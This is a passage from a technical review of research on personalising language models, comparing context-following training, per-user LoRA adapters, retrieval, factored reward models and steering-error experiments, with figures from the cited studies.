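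The choice of reward also mattered. Compared with training on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, training on multiple-choice questions alone reduced accuracy on open questions by 13.1 points. Training on open questions alone reduced accuracy by 18.2 points on multiple-choice questions and by 3.7 points on open questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the judges' scores were too unstable to learn from on their own. If so, a developer can't train a steerable model using only another language model's judgments of whether each user would be pleased.

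Later work has mostly changed the reward. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) has the model infer the intent behind a question before it answers. A judge scores the answer against a list of points that matter to that user, and the reward is this score minus penalties, including one for length. The length penalty probably discourages the model from covering every point at tedious length. But if it is the same for every user, it reintroduces a pooled preference for short answers into a personalised reward.

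*COPE* (2026) multiplies a score for completeness by a score for personalisation, so a reply that fails the task scores zero even if its tone is exactly right. Adding the scores could still give that reply some credit. *COPE* represents each user by an embedding that stays fixed while reinforcement learning updates the shared weights, so it already combines a shared model with a small amount of numerical personal data.

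*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate model to infer a user's profile and rewrite the request before the assistant sees it. The reward combines the profile's accuracy with the improvement in the assistant's answer. This fits fairly well with the view that context is enough, because all the training goes into writing a better prompt.

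All these rewards depend on knowing what the user prefers. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), which builds a personalised reward model for agents, warns that developers have to disentangle a user's behaviour before they can treat it as a reliable sign of preference. Google's golfer, for example, is at the course only for his son's sake. If a developer trained on his photographs without accounting for that, reinforcement learning would make the model better at recommending golf to him.

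Several other experiments train a shared model to respond to context. Examples include Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning on steering error, fine-tuning on PrefEval, and Spectrum Tuning, a post-training method meant to keep models responsive to new information.

### Starting in pretraining

All of these recipes start from a model that has finished pretraining. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should attend to people's preferences at every stage. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that is steerable from pretraining onwards.

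They explain the idea with a model that has learned from Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next word x_t, an ordinary model has to guess from the preceding text which source f it is in:

p(x_t | text) = Σ_f p(x_t | text, f) · p(f | text)

A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise p(Reddit | text), and the model continues in that style regardless of what anyone wanted. If the developer supplies f as a separate input, the model doesn't have to infer it from the text. Castillo and colleagues replaced the two sources with 844 features of meaning obtained from another model's activations. During pretraining, they gave their model labels showing which features were present or absent in the next stretch of text. The model learned to rely on these labels because they contained information about that text that the preceding words did not.

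The researchers report that the model steered more strongly than a comparable model from the Pythia family, and about as well as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on over 20 times as much text. In a fairer comparison, a 400-million-parameter version also steered better than an ordinary model of the same size that they trained in the same way. But users write sentences, which have to be translated into the 844 features. The researchers checked their translator against settings derived from labelled examples, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Looking up features with similar descriptions scored 0.03, and a trained correction raised this to 0.41, so a plain request still sets the features only roughly.

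### What the laboratories disclose

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced on X that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. OpenAI confirmed the change on Threads. Users had already been making this request, so the improvement must have come from something OpenAI changed. Altman didn't say in his announcement whether the company had retrained the model, reworded its hidden instructions or added a filter. The episode is therefore good evidence that a clear prompt had not been enough, but weaker evidence that training fixed the problem.

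The change also let users opt out of em dashes without altering the default for everyone else. This is a very small example of what user-conditioned training aims for. But em dashes are unusually easy to check for with a program, so success there doesn't show whether ChatGPT will obey a request for less flattery.

OpenAI says it may use people's custom instructions to improve its models, which hints at its methods. Castillo and colleagues also cite work by Wallace and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, on training models to prioritize some instructions over others. Among open models, Lee and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 2 with system messages to keep its responses consistent, and that Orca's developers used them to elicit step-by-step explanations. Current assistants have therefore probably had some training in obeying context. But these disclosures don't include the proportion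 of training data involved or a comparison with a model trained without it, so outsiders can't calculate how much of ChatGPT's steerability comes from such training.

### What the training requires

The published recipes are small enough for a university group. All three in the table below relied on language models to supply the preferences.

| | Lee and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
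|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 197,000 system messages | 1,500 simulated people in the largest task | 1,000 simulated people |
| Training examples | 197,000 | About 1 million over all tasks | 18,000 |
| Source of preferences | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o and other models | GPT-5 |
| Model trained | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
| Evaluation | GPT-4 Turbo and human raters | GPT-4o and 50 people | GPT-5-Chat and multiple choice |

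A single run of FSPO took 64 processor-hours, using eight A100 graphics processors for eight hours. The whole project took about 4,000 processor-hours, enough for more than 60 such runs, because the researchers had to try different datasets and designs. Jiang and colleagues used eight of the newer H100 processors. Their model wrote roughly 128,000 answers over about 500 training steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. A fifth of these went to three GPT-5-Chat judges, for a total of about 77,000 judgements for one small model.

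Good data is also hard to get. Only about 30 per cent of the questions that Jiang and colleagues generated passed their filters, which removed any that a model could answer without reading the conversation. Singh and colleagues say they used synthetic preferences because no large, high-quality public dataset of real people's preferences suited their purpose. They also cite an estimate that simulated feedback costs a fiftieth as much as feedback from crowdworkers.

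The published work cut back most on evaluation. The 50 participants in Singh and colleagues' study each answered 11 test questions, giving 550 comparisons. That is enough to detect an average effect, but far too few to show whether a method fails people with unusual combinations of wishes. A laboratory would need many more participants, and would have to repeat at least some of the tests for each new model. It would also have to check that the model hadn't become worse at other things. This seems affordable for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

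### Whether synthetic users teach synthetic preferences

When a language model generates a persona, such as a 53-year-old travel writer, and labels the answers she would prefer, those labels may reflect a stereotype. A model trained on many such personas could become very good at satisfying simulated users rather than real people. The risk is greater if the model judging the results comes from the same family as the one that generated the personas, because the test then repeats the assumptions of the training data.

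Singh and colleagues reply that their simulated people are less predictable than this suggests. If a description didn't settle which of two answers the person would like, they had a model choose at random and add the new taste to the description. This step reduced the uncertainty of the preference labels from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, to 0.13. So the original descriptions had determined very little, and much of what distinguished each person came from chance. This limits stereotyping, but the simulated people's tastes may not be related to each other in the way real people's are, and they are probably more consistent than real people, whose moods change.

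The researchers borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers train robots in many randomly varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation. They then tested it on 50 people. Each participant chose between answers to nine questions, and the model used those choices to personalise its answers to 11 others. Participants preferred the personalised answers over the original model's 68 per cent of the time, and over those from a model fine-tuned on the same data without personalisation 72 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Preferences learned from synthetic people therefore carry over to real ones to some extent.

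However, the study leaves out much of what users ask for. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept the answers similar in length, removed formatting and matched the number of viewpoints, so a participant who wanted terse replies could not get them. The questions were mostly about recommendations, and no participant saw answers from a model that had simply been told what they liked.

Singh and colleagues also tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between answers, many of them on political and moral subjects. It predicted the choices of people it had not seen with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.7 per cent for pooled training. This shows that conditioning on the user also helps when the users are real, though it doesn't validate the use of synthetic users.

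The objection that simulated users are unrealistic matters more when the model has to infer preferences than when it only has to follow stated ones. To infer from a few clues that a travel writer would rather volunteer outdoors, the model needs to know which tastes tend to go together in real people, and invented people may mislead it. Training examples for following stated preferences can be quite artificial, because a simulated user who hates em dashes for no reason teaches the model to leave them out just as well as a real user would.

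## The case for training separate parameters for each user

Those who favour separate parameters think that much of what people want from an assistant is hard to describe. A person can ask for shorter answers, but few people could describe how they write a letter of condolence, because a writer's style consists of many small habits of word order, rhythm and emphasis. Someone who reliably picks one draft over another may not know what the chosen drafts have in common. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that people often can't fully explain why they prefer one response. When people can't explain a preference, they can't write it into a standing instruction, so the system has to learn it from what they have written or chosen.

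In the notation above, a personalised model samples its answer from P(y | x, c; θ + Δ_u), where all users share θ and Δ_u is specific to user u.

### A personal adapter

Most personal adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two smaller matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is usually small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers instead of the dk numbers in W.

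Suppose a developer gives each user a rank-8 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B and attaches it to the query and value projections, two matrices that help each of the 32 layers decide which earlier words to use and what to take from them. The query matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096, and the value matrix maps 4,096 to 1,024. The adapter therefore has

32 × [8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024)] = 3,407,872 weights

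At two bytes per weight, this comes to 6.8 megabytes, about the size of a large photograph. A million users would need 6.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and 700 million would need about 4.8 petabytes, which a large company can afford. Serving the adapters is harder than storing them, because the system has to load the right one for each request while answering many users at once.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested adapters of this kind on Llama 2 7B. They first fine-tuned the model on other people's data to teach it the task, then froze it and trained a separate adapter on each test user's history. If the history contained pairs, such as a film and the tag the user gave it, they trained the adapter to produce the tag. If it contained only tweets, they trained the adapter to predict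 the next word in them.

### Adapters against retrieval

The usual alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the user's history for the items most relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval doesn't require training the model, but, as *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) notes, it adds delay and the items have to fit in the context. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) is an early comparison of the two approaches, and Tan and colleagues' results also allow them to be compared.

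The researchers used seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past reviews, tags, papers and posts. For each task, they tested the 100 users with the longest histories. ROUGE-1 in the table measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

| Task | No personalisation | Four retrieved items | Adapter alone | Adapter and four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a citation (accuracy) | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
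| Categorise news (accuracy) | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Tag a film (accuracy) | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.645 |
| Predict a product rating (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Write a news headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Write a paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrase a tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

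The adapter alone beat the unpersonalised model on every task, but prompting with four retrieved items beat the adapter on five of the seven. Combining the two methods beat retrieval alone on every task, though often by very little. The adapter's advantage shrank as the number of retrieved items grew, presumably because the prompt then contained more of the history that the adapter had learned from.

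Adapters were more useful when the history held nothing close to the request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 items least similar to each request. For paper titles, the score with one retrieved item fell from 0.505 to 0.475, no better than the unpersonalised model, while the adapter's score fell from 0.519 to 0.493. One would expect this if the adapter had learned habits that run through everything a person writes but may not be obvious in any single item. For tweets, retrieval stayed ahead even with the irrelevant history.

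Retrieval has improved too. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) trained the component that selects items from a user's history and improved on an unpersonalised model by an average of 15.3 per cent across LaMP, without any weights for individual users. Context windows have also grown. The film-tagging histories averaged 56 items, or roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the product-rating histories, which were the longest, averaged about 200,000 tokens. Some models can now read either in full, so a prompt no longer has to leave out most of the history.

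Many researchers now combine per-user adapters with retrieval. Earlier hybrids used a user's whole history both to train the adapter and as a database to search. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) instead divides the work between retrieval and fine-tuning. This makes sense if adapters are better at learning recurring habits and retrieval is better at supplying particular facts, but it implies that parameters alone aren't the best way to personalise a model.

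### Imitating a writer

Overlap with a user's own words is a crude measure of style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked readers to judge style instead. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and the models worked from the same prompt, which was far better than one an ordinary user would write. It contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style by literature students, and an outline of what should happen in the passage.

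For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the events in each one, and trained the copy to reproduce the excerpt from its description. They left the excerpts that the test passages were based on out of the training data.

The same 28 trained writers, now serving as expert readers, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between AI and human passages without knowing which was which. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The table converts these into approximate percentages.

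| Readers and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning raised the odds ratio for experts' style judgements from 0.16 to 8.16. The fine-tuned models also beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors. This is the most persuasive evidence for separate parameters, because the prompt was detailed and people rather than a language model judged the results.

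The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of training the weights, because the prompted models saw 20 excerpts while the fine-tuned ones learned from every book the author had published, typically about three million tokens. The researchers didn't test a prompt containing several whole novels. Readers never compared prompted and fine-tuned passages directly, and each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. More books did not bring larger gains within the range studied, which suggests that a smaller collection might have been enough. But an ordinary user has emails and messages, which may be much less distinctive than Rushdie's novels.

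It is also unclear what the fine-tuning taught. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trace part of the experts' dislike of prompted text to its clichés. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped partly by removing the assistant's usual mannerisms as well as by adding the author's. If most of the benefit came from removing those mannerisms, a developer could get much of it by training one shared model to write with fewer clichés, without training a separate model for each author.

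### Shared features and a short personal vector

Novelists and the heaviest users of a review site produce a lot of data, but most people produce too little to train a model from scratch for each of them. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as their method, PReF, to perform equally well.

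PReF assumes that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to the same few qualities. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Barreto and colleagues proposed the same structure at about the same time:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network, shared by all users, that takes a question and an answer and scores the answer on several features. The vector w_u contains a weight for each feature, which represents how much user u cares about that feature. The user's reward is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. Recommender systems have long predicted film ratings in a similar way.

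Suppose a user's weights on two features, terseness and warmth, are 2 and −1. A curt answer scores 0.9 for terseness and 0.2 for warmth, so its reward is 1.6. A chatty answer scores 0.3 and 0.8, so its reward is −0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the user prefers the curt answer is 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or about 86 per cent.

In reality nobody names the features in advance. The developer collects comparisons from many people, records who made each one, and fits φ and all the weight vectors together. A comparison in which user u chose y_c over y_r adds this loss:

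log(1 + exp(−w_u · [φ(x, y_c) − φ(x, y_r)]))

When a new user arrives, the developer freezes φ and minimises the same loss over w_u alone. This is logistic regression with at most a few dozen unknowns, which a computer solves quickly and reliably. A vector of 32 weights at 16 bits each takes 64 bytes, so the vectors for a million users would need less storage than ten of the adapters described earlier.

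The features have to be learned in a way that accounts for differences between raters. Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model, and this worked no better than the pooled model itself. In their theoretical analysis, the number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons from each. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the error bound shrinks roughly as √((a/n + b)/m), where a measures how much the model's loss varies within one rater's comparisons and b how much it varies between raters. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces only the a/n term.

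A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues found that the advantage of personal over pooled scoring grew as n rose to 40, but writing 40 answers to deliver one takes a lot of computation. Other methods use the reward to guide the model's choice of words as it writes.

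### How many comparisons a new user must supply

Bose and colleagues measured how often their model, LoRe, correctly predicted which of two answers a new user would prefer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| New users | Comparisons from each | LoRe | Pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| 643 real people from the PRISM dataset | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
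| 20 real people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |

A ten-point gain on PRISM from four comparisons would be remarkable. But real people are clearly harder to predict than simulated ones, and the advantage on the Reddit summaries was small even after 50 comparisons.

The gains may also be fragile. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reran several methods on simulated users with very different tastes. For new users, LoRe got 88.6 per cent right and PReF 81.1 per cent, both worse than the pooled model's 90.5 per cent. The paper's own factored method reached 95.1 per cent. The paper's set-up evidently differed from that of Bose and colleagues, since the untrained reference model scored much lower than in their experiment. Researchers also tend to tune their own method most carefully. Still,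 a developer couldn't assume that a personal vector would improve on no personalisation. PReF got 94.4 per cent right for users in its training data, so its weakness was in adapting to new users.

Choosing the comparisons carefully reduces the number each user has to make. PReF shows the user the pair of answers for which its estimate of w_u is least certain. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random. They then tried the method on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and 15 more to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time (confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent).

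### Whether comparisons reveal more than words

This evidence supports separate parameters only if the comparisons reveal something that the user couldn't have stated. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with PRISM, whose participants had written their own system prompts. Answers that followed those prompts beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7 per cent of the time after five comparisons and 80.2 per cent after ten. But a language model simulated the users' judgements of the answers, and the researchers had also used simulated judgements to fill gaps in the training data, so PReF may partly have learned to match the simulated judgements rather than the users' own preferences.

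In another test, Barreto and colleagues put ten of a user's choices into the prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked them to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance, while personal weights fitted to the same ten choices were right about 70 per cent of the time. The users were simulated and had odd tastes: each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its number of adverbs. A language model that predicts people will prefer helpful answers would struggle to detect such tastes. The result shows that fitted weights can pick up a pattern that a prompted model misses, but real tastes may be closer to what language models predict, and these two models are now old.

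Shenfeld and colleagues' attempt to interpret their features also suggests that a written description of a user's preferences may be enough. When they showed GPT-4 the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature and asked for a label, it gave names such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". A system could turn a user's weights on these features into a sentence for the prompt. Singh and colleagues' untrained model did well when given an accurate description, so the assistant might not need separate parameters for each user, even if people need the comparisons to discover what they want.

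### Privacy, new models and inspection

An adapter trained on someone's messages is personal data, and Tan and colleagues warn that a personalised model might reveal private details. They also argue that adapters can protect privacy, because a user who has the base model can train one on her own computer without sending her history to anyone. This is possible with open models but not with ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI doesn't release.

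With a closed model, users could disguise their text before uploading it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services*, found that adapters performed poorly when trained directly on text altered for privacy, but that adding a token-reconstruction task made the results competitive. They tested the method on general tasks, and disguising the words seems particularly harmful when the aim is to learn someone's style. Privacy is easier to protect with factored models, since a user's own device could fit the short vector.

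Every user's adapter also needs retraining when the developer replaces the model, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. At the $25 per million tokens that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, one pass through an average film-tagging history would cost about 13 cents, and one through an average product-rating history about $5. For a million users, that is between $130,000 and $5 million per release, although a company would presumably pay less to train its own model. The company would also have to keep everyone's history for the next retraining, which weakens the privacy argument. A factored reward model can remain usable after the assistant is replaced because it is separate from the assistant. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, personalised GPT-4o's answers using features learned by a small Qwen model from another company, Alibaba.

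Users can't inspect an adapter the way they can inspect an instruction. If the woman from the earlier example trained one on chatty messages to her family, it might make her work emails chatty too, and she couldn't find the responsible weights and change them. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* notes that existing adapter methods lack a control for balancing a user's persona against the task at hand. A short vector with labelled features is easier to understand, and a developer could show each weight as a slider. But the labels are only approximate. As Shenfeld and colleagues explain, different sets of features can produce exactly the same rewards if the weights change to match, so a feature labelled "formality" may not match what the user means by formality.

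## Whether a request changes the output as asked, and nothing else

The simplest test of the three positions uses one plainly stated request, placed just before the model's answer. The model doesn't have to infer the preference or retrieve it from a memory, so this is the case where prompts should be most likely to be enough.

Chang and colleagues built their test around rewriting, where a user supplies a text and asks for a version that is, for example, harder to read or slightly longer. Rewriting suits the test because the original text is a fixed starting point, so a program can measure both the requested change and any others.

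### Steering error and its two parts

Of the four formulas that Chang and colleagues used to score texts, the one for reading difficulty, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates the American school grade a reader would need:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

To make the four scales comparable, they measured 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps, then rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95 per cent of these texts ran from 0 to 1.

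| Attribute | What the formula measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Length of sentences and words | Grade 2.8 | Grade 12.9 |
| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, compared with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Vocabulary variety | How long the text runs before its words start to repeat | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

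Each text is then a point with four coordinates in what the researchers call a goal space. The source text is z₀, the goal is z* and the model's output is ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output, ‖z* − ẑ‖.

A model can miss the goal by moving the text the wrong distance or in the wrong direction, so Chang and colleagues split the error in two. Miscalibration is the error along the line from z₀ to z*, divided by the distance the user asked for. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the distance the text moved at right angles to that line, divided by the total distance it moved.

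Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. On the scales for difficulty and formality, the source is at (0.3, 0.4) and the goal is at (0.6, 0.4), which raises the reading level from about grade 5.8 to grade 8.9. The model produces a text at (0.5, 0.6). The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. The model raised difficulty by 0.2 of the 0.3 requested, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. It also raised formality by 0.2, out of a total movement of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.71.

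Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change the user requested and the change the model made. A score of 0 means the text moved along the requested line, and a score of 1 means it moved at a right angle to it. The 0.71 in the example corresponds to 45 degrees, because the text became more formal by as much as it became harder to read.

### How models handled plain requests

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests in all. Each goal was to change three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and leave the fourth alone. A template turned the goal into a sentence, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Chang and colleagues scored the results in the same broad bands, so a model didn't have to guess an exact number. The prompt also told the model to change nothing else, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural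 or otherwise awkward".

Picking attribute levels at random would have given a median steering error of 0.770. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model from Meta in the test, had a median of 0.452, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had 0.429. So both models responded to the requests, but they reduced the median error by less than half compared with random choice.

Larger models came closer to changing the output by the amount requested. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, hardly improved. The lowest median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. A move in a random direction through four dimensions would typically score about 0.92. Within model families from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, newer and larger models also had lower miscalibration but about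 the same orthogonality.

These scores somewhat exaggerate how often models changed something the user hadn't mentioned. When a request covers three attributes, orthogonality also rises if the model changes them in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for 0.6 more difficulty and 0.2 more formality, and the model raises both by 0.3, orthogonality is 0.45 even though nothing else changed. The broad scoring bands reduce this problem but don't remove it. Getting the proportions wrong is still a failure to follow the request, but a milder one than making a text formal when the user never mentioned formality.

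Requests to change only reading difficulty provide better evidence of side effects. Chang and colleagues plotted how Llama 3.3 70B moved texts when asked to change their difficulty but not their formality, and found a trend from easy and informal towards hard and formal. Difficult texts are often formal in ordinary writing too, but the formulas for difficulty and formality measure different things, and a writer can change one without the other. A hospital letter, for instance, can be formal and still use short words and sentences.

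The model was less accurate on requests that went against this correlation. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The largest models from the other three companies also did worse on the opposed requests. Someone who wants formal, easy prose is therefore likely to get a worse result than someone who wants formal, difficult prose, even if both requests are equally clear.

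The correlations in ordinary writing may not be the only cause. In a small additional analysis, Chang and colleagues used a regression to predict the attributes of Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites from the source text and the request, then examined the prediction errors. For many pairs of attributes that rose together in the source texts, the errors moved in opposite directions. The model apparently added some associations of its own, which would make the problem harder to fix by choosing more varied source texts.

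### More detailed prompts and repeated attempts

A short template may be a poor prompt. Chang and colleagues also tried several alternatives on Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model propose specific edits before rewriting, or gave it concrete advice such as using fewer contractions. They also removed the instruction to leave everything else alone. Adding the advice and removing that instruction reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about the level of the 70B model. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

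Telling the model to change nothing else made it worse at the change users wanted. A small model seems to respond to this instruction partly by doing less. But the researchers compared prompts only on this 8-billion-parameter model, and careful wording probably helps least on a model this small. Their results don't show that better prompts would fail on GPT-4.1, let alone on a newer model.

They then used best-of-N sampling to test whether the model could produce good rewrites at all, keeping whichever of its N attempts had the lowest steering error. With only four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1 with one. Its median orthogonality was 0.673, also better than any model's with a single attempt. But each further doubling of N, up to 128, reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

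Good rewrites were therefore possible but rare. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being good, the chance of at least one good answer in N attempts is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 4 per cent for 4 attempts and 72 per cent for 128. A user who sends one request will almost always get a bad answer. This favours training, because reinforcement learning can make good answers more likely only if the model sometimes writes them. If none of the 128 rewrites had come close, training would have had little to reward.

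Some of the gain from best-of-N comes from luck, though. Even a model that ignored the request would get closer to the goal in its best attempt than in a typical one, because its attempts vary. Best-of-N also relies on a program that uses the goal's exact coordinates to pick the closest attempt. Someone who wants a warmer letter has no such coordinates and would have to read the drafts.

### When people do the steering

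Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, make the distinction between possible and obtainable outputs precise. Let r be a user's reward for an output, r*_X the highest reward that any conceivable output could earn, and r*_S the highest reward among outputs the model can produce. If the user ends up with output h, the shortfall is

r*_X − r(h) = (r*_X − r*_S) + (r*_S − r(h))

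The first bracket is the producibility gap, which only a more capable model can close. The second is the steerability gap, which remains because the user can't get the model to produce the best output it is capable of.

To measure the second gap alone, Vafa and colleagues had a model write the target and then asked people to get the model to reproduce it. In their study of language models, each of five models rewrote news headlines in a particular style. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts to make the same model turn the original into the rewrite. Their prompts could use words from the original headline but not words from the target, so they had to describe what they wanted.

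The study had 62 participants and 118 target headlines. A separate group of raters said they would be very satisfied with the result only 17 per cent of the time. Practice didn't help, since the fifth headline was closer to the target than the first in 47 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Satisfaction scores were similar across the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

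This result supports the argument that many people struggle to write effective prompts, but the task was harder than most real ones. Participants had to match a particular headline, whereas a user would usually accept many different ones, and if she knew which words she wanted, she could normally type them. The low scores reflect both the difficulty of describing a style and the model's failure to follow the description, and the headline study doesn't show how much each contributed.

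In a larger study of image models, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite participants' first prompts without seeing the target image or the image the first prompt had produced. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that people made between their first and best attempts. About half of the improvement that looks like skill in revising prompts could therefore be luck from trying several variations.

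The researchers also let people steer by typing one prompt and then choosing between variations of the resulting picture, instead of rewriting the prompt. They used reinforcement learning on simulated users to decide how different the variations should be, and left the image model unchanged. On pictures made from ordinary captions, the final image was closer to the target than the first in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent when participants revised their prompts. The average improvement was also about twice as large.

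That result supports improving the interface more than retraining the assistant. But comparing several versions of a long letter would take much longer than comparing pictures, which people can do at a glance.

### Training on steering error

Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on an easier version of their test. This version measured only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was for a change in one of them. For each of 3,072 requests, the model wrote 64 rewrites, and training used only the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest. The main runs took about a day and a half on four graphics processors.

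The researchers tested the model on 1,024 requests about 64 texts it hadn't seen in training. The table gives averages, which aren't comparable with the medians from the four-attribute test.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
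| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the average steering error by 60 per cent, and a single attempt by the trained model was better than the best of 128 by the original. This is strong evidence that a shared model can learn to follow such requests more closely. It also suggests that these requests don't require separate weights for each user, since everyone who asks for simpler prose wants the text changed in roughly the same direction.

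The improvement came from moving texts the right distance, however, and side effects did not decrease. The original model's miscalibration of 0.986 is close to the score of 1 that a model would get by returning every text unchanged, and Llama copied the source word for word in 13.2 per cent of cases. Copying produces no side effects, which kept the original model's orthogonality low. After training, the model stopped copying and made much larger edits, with about the same orthogonality as before. That is some progress, but the model still changed things it was not asked to change.

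The untrained model used as the starting point also made unusually small changes. The prompt again told it to change nothing else, and in the main test Llama 3.1 8B had come closer to moving texts the requested distance without that instruction. The gain might have been smaller in a comparison with the untrained model under its best prompt.

Chang and colleagues report that training helped the model control difficulty and formality independently, even on requests to change both, which it had never practised. Before training, average orthogonality (a measure of side effects, where lower is better) was 0.216 when the two attributes had to move together and 0.330 when they had to move apart. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because side effects grew on the requests that had been easier, while they fell only slightly on the harder ones. Treating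 the two kinds of request equally is useful to people with unusual wishes, but here that equality came mostly from worse results for people with common ones.

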